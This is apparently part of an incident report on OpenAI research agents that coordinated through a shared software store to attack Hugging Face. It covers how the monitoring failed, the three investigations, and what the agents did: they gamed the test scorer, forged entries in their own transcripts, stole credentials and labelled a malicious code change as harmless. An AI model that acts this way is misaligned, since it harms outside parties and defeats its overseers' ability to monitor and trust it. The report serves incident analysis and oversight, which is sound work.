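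The three alerts in the table concerned network activity, a failed service and unusual use of accounts. None came from reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly in its internal coding work, not in research runs like these. It estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The estimate is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and did not give a false-alarm rate. A monitor that produced 1,000 false alarms a day would have been little use.

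More alarms might not have been enough. On 27 June, responders already knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but the evaluation continued. On 5 July, the incident-response leaders did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On 5 July, the leaders most needed one account that linked the May observations, the June alert and the failed store.

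OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This makes people less likely to wait for certainty, as long as serious alerts are rare enough for the teams to keep following the rule.

Better identity records would also have helped. Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same login for the software store, so investigators could not tell from the login alone which agent had written a message. They had to work this out later by matching messages with transcripts.

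OpenAI also had a useful clue in its test results. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A company with too few reviewers could therefore start by reviewing agents that keep working on tasks no model has solved.

Random checks could have found the board too, though perhaps not on the first evening. METR writes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, and 1,200 of them used the board, a random sample of 100 agents would almost certainly include at least one that had used it. But when only 50 agents had joined, a sample of that size would have had a 22% chance of including one of them. Most transcripts were also extremely long, so a person could not have read 100 of them in an evening.

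Hugging Face, by contrast, could see the attack but not who was behind it, and it said in its first announcement that it did not know which model the attacker used. The two companies had no shared log, as is usual for organisations in what the Australian report calls an open environment. They connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it had seen the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation.

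### Three reconstructions of one attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each reconstructed the attack from different records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside computing service that the attacker had used. Hugging Face describes the attacker as one agent trying to steal the test's answers. OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions.

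METR could read the agents' reasoning and messages, and it came to a different conclusion. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution to steal. Better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents from trying to learn how the scorer works.

OpenAI selected METR's first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it leaves out many that did not. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

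Investigators need the order of events to tell who influenced whom, but the transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. It also traced 100 random messages back to their writers to find out how much was missing. The agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so METR had slightly more than 90% of that activity.

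Some of the remaining records were false, because the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and developed ways to make one command look like another. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these alterations were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are different from the ones METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

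Nobody could have read all this material in the time available. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. When one of the attackers gave a malicious code change a harmless description, the AI analyst did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

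The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no case in which an analyst lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. The results also depended on how investigators phrased the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches that included other kinds of tampering with the scorer found around 50%.

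Hugging Face also used AI analysts, which it says did in hours what would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the attacker's commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and this also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An overseer who plans to use AI for an investigation should therefore test it on realistic attack records beforehand. A company investigating its own agents' misconduct may also want to use a model from a different family than the agents.

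OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the agents learned this behaviour in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation covering such root causes could take weeks or months. Even within the period it examined, METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.
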